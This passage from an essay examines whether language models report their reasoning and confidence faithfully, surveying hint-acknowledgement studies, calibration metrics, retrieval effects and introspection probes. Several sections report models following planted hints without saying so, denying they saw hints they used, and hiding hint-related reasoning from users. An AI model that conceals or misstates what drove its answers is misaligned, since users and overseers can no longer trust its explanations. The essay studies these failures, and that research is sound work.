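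Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints included the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into a database. The hints changed a model's answer to the suggested one in 20 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning then acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

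| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
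| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more open about using hints. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39 per cent in Anthropic's and 75 per cent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Comparisons between related models within Young's study are better evidence of improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged more hints than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B more than the older QwQ-32B, by both methods. These are only two pairs, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. The number of parameters a model used made little difference to how often it acknowledged hints.

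The measured rate at which models acknowledge an influence can depend more on the choice of method than on the choice of model. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged the professor in 54 per cent of the cases where he had influenced them, compared with 97 per cent by the other method. It is easier for a model to mention the professor than to make clear that it is relying on him. Claude Sonnet 4's count also showed that models were least likely to acknowledge the claim that they had given the same answer before (36 per cent) and most likely to acknowledge the break-in (79 per cent).

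Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 95 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. This is worrying for anyone who uses retrieved documents, since a model may likewise fail to acknowledge the documents that helped it.

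Most users see little beyond the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint. When a model followed a hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning in 55 per cent of cases, in both places in 32 per cent and in neither in 12 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time and never in its answers. The search was crude because it missed paraphrases and counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model might use for other reasons. But the choice of words alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's.

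### Whether an omission is a false report

If Otto's nurse asks where the museum is and he replies "53rd Street", he hasn't lied about his notebook by not mentioning it. Similarly, the researchers in these tests ask a model to choose an option, not to list everything that affected its choice. The model's reasoning may not be about itself at all. When someone working out a sum on paper writes "carry the two", she is writing a step in the calculation, not describing her mind. We can ask whether the step is correct and whether she used it, but it is strange to ask whether she reported herself accurately.

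Citations deserve some of the same tolerance, even though Wallat and colleagues point out that to attribute something is to indicate its cause. A scholar who has known a fact for years may look up a reference for it, and we don't think she is pretending to have learned it there. Her citation is there so that readers can check the fact. In the terms used for Clara and the council's notice, the reference is an endorsed reason and may not be a cause. She makes a false report if she adds, "I got this from the reference."

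Models' reports are sometimes false rather than just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work that found reasoning models denying that they had seen any hint while using it in their answers. Such a denial is wrong about what the prompt contained as well as about what the model used.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue in the most detail that researchers have confused incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model's answer depends on so many calculations that any short text has to leave most of them out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention a hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. They then ran other tests on the same reasoning, including one that replaced it with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For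 one model and one kind of hint, it changed in 60 per cent of cases, so the reasoning there affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. They take this as a sign that the hint often shapes the reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would reach about 89 per cent over 16 independent attempts, and the user normally sees only one attempt. Extra attempts also did little to raise the small models' chance of mentioning hints in the metadata or black squares that marked the suggested option.

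Their best argument uses causal mediation, which separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer. They compare it with *p* in the original run, which had no hint and reasoning written without one:

- direct effect: the change in *p* from adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning
- indirect effect: the change in *p* from leaving the hint out but substituting reasoning that the model wrote when it had the hint

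Suppose *p* is 10 per cent originally, 40 per cent with only the hint added and 30 per cent with only the reasoning replaced. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect 20. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning they substituted did not mention the professor. So the models' written reasoning affected their answers, rather than only justifying the professor's answer after they had picked it.

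This shows that the reasoning helps to produce the answer, but not that it explains why the model reasoned that way. Suppose Clara's brother praises a flat, and she then lists its advantages. The list might persuade a friend who has never heard her brother's opinion, and it might also be what persuades Clara. But the friend would not learn from it that Clara started looking for advantages because of her brother. Zaman and Srivastava say they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, only that failure to mention a hint is not enough to show that reasoning is unfaithful. Their own method of detecting mentions was poor. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of those that existed. Their other tests gave the same results when they used only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

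Reasoning can also go wrong without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models took blatantly illogical shortcuts without acknowledging them. When the researchers showed the models these solutions in a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its own solutions with a confirmed shortcut. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged a step in 40 of its other solutions, where nobody had confirmed an error, so it may just have been judging too strictly. Even if its judgments were accurate, it may not have noticed the shortcuts while taking them.

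### What an unmentioned hint means on each view of self-knowledge

On the transparency view, a model explains its answer by considering what supports that answer. A professor's opinion is some evidence that an answer is right, so a model that accepts it as evidence should mention it. Black squares next to an option are not evidence, so a model could omit them and still give every reason it endorsed. But Moran assumes that a thinker's reasons determine what it believes. If a model gives the suggested answer only with the hint, yet its stated reasons are equally good with and without the hint, those reasons did not determine its answer.

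Gertler and Song et al. both hold that introspection requires access that others lack. On their view, even a model that mentions the professor hasn't shown that it can introspect, since anybody can read the prompt. Clark could treat the prompt as the model's own record and count consulting it as something like introspection. But the prompt shows only that the hint was there. To know that the hint changed its answer, the model would need to know what it would have answered without it.

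Alternatively, the model may form its belief partly by writing the reasoning, as the indirect effects suggest. Eve, in Facchin and Rucinska's account, works out what she feels in a similar way, by writing in her diary. The model's text would then help shape the belief, but it could still omit what prompted the writing, just as Eve's diary could leave out her mother's remark.

The interpretive view doesn't easily explain why a model leaves out the professor's opinion. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings because people don't usually think of position as a reason to prefer a pair. But an expert's opinion is a plausible reason to change an answer, and it appears in the prompt, so a model that explained its choice the way an observer would ought to mention it. A model that doesn't is probably arguing for the answer rather than interpreting itself. Young suggests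 that training may contribute to this, because models rewarded only for correct answers may learn to leave suspicious influences out of the text that users see.

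## Whether stated confidence tracks beliefs drawn from external material

A model that never mentions the professor's hint can still say how sure it is of its answer, and this is the easiest of its self-reports to check. Researchers can collect many answers that the model gave with 80 per cent confidence and count how many are right, whereas checking a stated reason requires finding out what produced the answer.

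That count compares the report with the facts, not with the model's own state. A model, like Otto, can therefore describe its certainty accurately and still be badly calibrated. It could also give well-calibrated numbers without consulting its own state, as a forecaster might say "70 per cent" after looking up how often it rained on similar days.

### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* answers into bins according to the model's confidence. For each bin *Bₘ* they take the difference between the share of correct answers (acc) and the average confidence (conf). They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

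ECE = Σ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |acc(*Bₘ*) − conf(*Bₘ*)|

Suppose model X answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90 per cent confidence, of which four are right, and five with 60 per cent confidence, of which two are right. The first bin is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, so

ECE = (5/10 × 0.1) + (5/10 × 0.2) = 0.15

Model Y also gets six of the ten right, but its stated confidence is 60 per cent every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong answers.

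A second measure, AUROC, detects this failure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, as Llama 3.3 70B was in the word-pair test after feedback. Model X has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

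| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.24 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and model X scores slightly better here.

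### A model's estimate that it knows

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, concluded that T5, BART and GPT-2 did not give well-calibrated probabilities to their answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made these models much less accurate and worse calibrated.

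Kadavath and colleagues then had each model answer a question, read its answer back, and judge whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". The models judged their answers better when they could also see several other answers they had produced to the same question.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of how likely it is to be right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the share that were right as the correct value of P(IK), so 20 right answers gave a value of two-thirds. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86 there, but they were often badly calibrated on other kinds of task.

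Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is about the world, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on who gave it. P(IK) seems to be about the model itself, since different models know different things. But Kadavath and colleagues admit that the model may only be learning how hard a question is in general.

When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18 per cent. This rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) across a large set of trivia questions. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

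Hints had a similar effect on mathematical word problems. P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the model, but P(IK) was lower with them than with correct ones. Hints from a different problem reduced P(IK).

The model was trained on bare questions, so it had not simply learned to raise its estimate whenever an article was present. It evidently took some account of the article's content. But P(IK) is a prediction of success, not a report of a belief the model already has. The model gives its estimate of 78 per cent before it answers, and that figure does not show whether it already knew the fact or can find it in the article. Anyone who read the article would also expect the model to do better. The increase in the average does not show that P(IK) rose by the right amount, either.

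### Confidence with and without the model's word

Researchers have several other ways to obtain a confidence score, and some of them do not ask the model anything about itself.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Does it rely on the model's own report? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model finds the words of its answer | No |
| Agreement across samples | The share of repeated answers that match the most common one | No |
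| Stated percentage | The model writes a number or a phrase such as "almost certain" | Yes |
| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | Yes, though it need not write the judgment |
| Probe | A separate classifier that reads the model's internal states | No |

Token probabilities can be low merely because the model could have phrased the answer in many ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington". Measuring agreement between answers requires running the model many times, and the model may repeat the same mistake in every run.

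Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases in which a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. They had apparently learned to detect the model's own verdict. That makes them poor detectors of truth, but an introspective report of confidence ought to match the verdict they detect.

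A probe of a model's internal states may also detect nothing that a reader of its output couldn't. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write free-form answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text does at least as well as internal probes.

One can assess a retrieval system's answers without relying on the model's stated confidence. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*. They first use a statistical filter to keep only passages that have a high chance of coming from the correct source. A classifier based on the model's attention then estimates whether the answer is consistent with those passages. This might help a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can report its own confidence.

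### What unhelpful and contradictory pages do

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model received three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, then gave an answer and its confidence in it as a percentage. Across models and search methods, ECE averaged over the question sets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68. So the models' confidence typically differed from their accuracy by 40 percentage points or more, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

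To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, average confidence stayed about the same but calibration became much worse. ECE rose by 31.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and by 35.1 per cent for a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Confidence rose when the added passages were on the right topic but did not answer the question, and also when they were unrelated to it, although neither kind gave the models a reason to be more confident.

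These models always had at least one good passage. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also tested models with no passages and with ten unhelpful ones chosen to resemble the question. The table gives Brier scores for a Llama model on simple factual questions in English.

| Passages in the context | Stated confidence | Agreement across 16 samples |
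|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| Ten unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 |
| Five helpful, five unhelpful | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Unhelpful passages worsened the agreement score but improved the score for stated confidence. The improvement does not establish that the model assessed itself more accurately. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, and models refused more often when all the passages were unhelpful, so the remaining answers may have been to different questions. A model can also get a good Brier score by giving low confidence to answers that are mostly wrong. In Chinese, with a Qwen model, unhelpful passages changed both scores only slightly.

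Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 3 per cent of questions, and 41 per cent of its answers were right. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined 36 per cent, and only 17 per cent of its answers were right. It also declined 36 per cent of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it declined none, and 86 per cent of its answers were right.

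Retrieval can therefore raise confidence more or less than accuracy, depending on what the search finds. Zhou and colleagues, who measured confidence by agreement, found that models with only unhelpful passages were strongly overconfident. With one helpful passage, the models were mostly underconfident, because their accuracy had risen more than their confidence. Liu and colleagues found overconfidence even with a helpful passage, but they used percentages stated by the models, and some of their questions required combining several facts.

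Stated confidence may be even less reliable on longer tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, although it still helped rank their attempts by likelihood of success. It also cites a survey's observation that stated confidence becomes more inflated as a model's context memory grows.

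A system could search for information only when the model's confidence is low. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested how well this might work on three sets of biomedical questions.

| Questions | Right without search | Right with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

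On MedXpertQA, where searching helped most, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model was probably guessing on most of these questions, and a correct guess need not come with higher confidence than an incorrect one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the opposite problem with tasks from a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on the tasks that the models had rated easy.

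### Teaching models to be less sure

Liu and colleagues trained models to follow three rules. A model should rely on what it learned in training if the passages contradict each other, ignore irrelevant passages, and answer as though it had no passages if none of them helps. The training used about 2,000 examples in which a model judged each passage, then the passages as a group, before answering and stating its confidence. The table shows their results averaged over the four models and four question sets.

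| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asking for a percentage | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Including the three rules in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Averaging stated confidence over repeated answers | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Training on judgments of the passages as well | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Training on suitable confidence numbers did not help on average unless the examples also included judgments of the passages. Stating the rules in the prompt improved calibration but not the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The best method still had an average ECE of 0.30, and Liu and colleagues cite a standard by which anything above 0.25 is unsatisfactory. They did not test larger models.

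Rewarding a model for well-chosen confidence can work much better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train a model to state its confidence on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and the model was overconfident about 3.2 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 88.5 per cent. Rescaling the original model's confidence instead lowered ECE to between 0.17 and 0.19, but left the model overconfident about more than half its wrong answers.

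Whether a model declines to answer is a poor guide to how well it can judge its answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse questions it had previously got wrong. When they then gave it ten unhelpful passages, it refused 68 per cent of the questions it should have been able to answer. A model trained instead on a mixture of helpful and unhelpful passages, always with the right answer as the target, was the best calibrated in that situation, but it never refused.

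### Introspection or knowing which questions are hard

Kadavath and colleagues say that a calibrated model must know something about what it knows. Naphade and colleagues object that calibration studies often confuse awareness of one's own state with the ability to judge a claim about the world. For example, a well-read person can say that an answer about Sweden's capital is probably right, whoever gave it. A defender of the transparency method would be less troubled by this objection, because on that view people find out what they believe about Sweden by considering Sweden.

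A more serious challenge is evidence that other models can predict whether a model will answer correctly just as well as the model itself can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time, and those of Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness, were right 78.2 per cent of the time. This comparison is weak, because Llama answered about 78 per cent of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about the same. But when the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, apparently because of its greater knowledge.

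Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. It then predicted its own success with 83.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.4 per cent for a version trained only on its own record. The first version had more training examples, but most were about other models. Much of what it needed to predict its own success was evidently general knowledge about which questions are hard, which answers are plausible and how models phrase wrong answers.

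The best evidence for introspection comes from experiments on a model's internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, which was reasonably well calibrated on trivia questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. They altered its internal state at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the request for a rating. Pushing this state towards high or low confidence changed the later rating. Copying the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

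Blocking the model's attention to different parts of the text indicated that it produced its rating by retrieving an assessment it had already made, rather than by rereading the question and answer. The stored assessment also predicted the rating better than token probabilities alone could, so the model was not just reporting how probable its words were. When the rating is accurate, it meets Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight standard, because an internal state causes the report about it.

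The model may not have been assessing the answer *as its own*. Kumaran and colleagues inserted the answer into a new prompt, relying on the fact that a model's internal state after a given text is the same whether it wrote or read that text. The model would therefore have formed the same assessment if someone else had supplied the same answer in the same place. It can report how convincing it finds the answer, but perhaps in the same way it would report on anyone else's.

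To test whether a model can tell what it knows, and not only which questions are generally hard, researchers need questions that are hard for one model and easy for another. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with two models trained on different text. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to trivia questions that only it could answer than to questions that only the other could answer, but the differences were small (46.3 against 40.8 per cent for one model, 47.7 against 40.9 for the other).

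Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made a similar comparison with probes. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states after reading the question or those of another model that had read the same question. Across all questions, using the model's own states gave little or no advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too.

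Ashuach and colleagues also tested the same probes only on questions where the models differed. A model's own states were more informative in all nine comparisons on factual questions, by about 5 per cent, but gave no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that memory retrieval explains the difference, since it is harder to tell from outside whether a particular model has stored a fact than whether a calculation is difficult. The probes show that a model's states contain this information, but not that the model uses it when it states its confidence.

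All these comparisons used questions without documents. Researchers could extend them by inventing 1,000 facts and training a model on a random half. They would then give the model a page about each fact, with a random half of the pages false, and ask for an answer and its confidence as a percentage. An observer, which would be an untrained copy of the model, would see the same pages and the model's answers and estimate whether each answer was right. Because the training facts would be chosen at random, the observer could not tell which ones the model had learned from how hard the questions seemed.

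Suppose the model keeps to what it learned whenever a page contradicts it, and otherwise believes the page. It will then repeat the page's claim in 750 cases. In 250 of these it had already learned the fact and the page is true. In the other 500 it had not learned the fact, and the page is true in half of them. Two-thirds of the 750 answers are therefore right. The observer could assign 67 per cent confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A model that could tell which facts it had already learned would assign 100 per cent to those 250 answers and 50 per cent to the rest. It would be equally well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.75.

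*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes altering a model's computation, asking the model whether anything changed and how sure it is, and scoring its confidence on calibration and on how much it helps to select the correct reports. The researchers could also intervene directly here, by copying the model's internal state just after its answer from a case where it had learned the fact into one where it had only the page to go on. Its stated confidence should then rise from 50 towards 100 per cent, even though the answer would be no more likely to be right.
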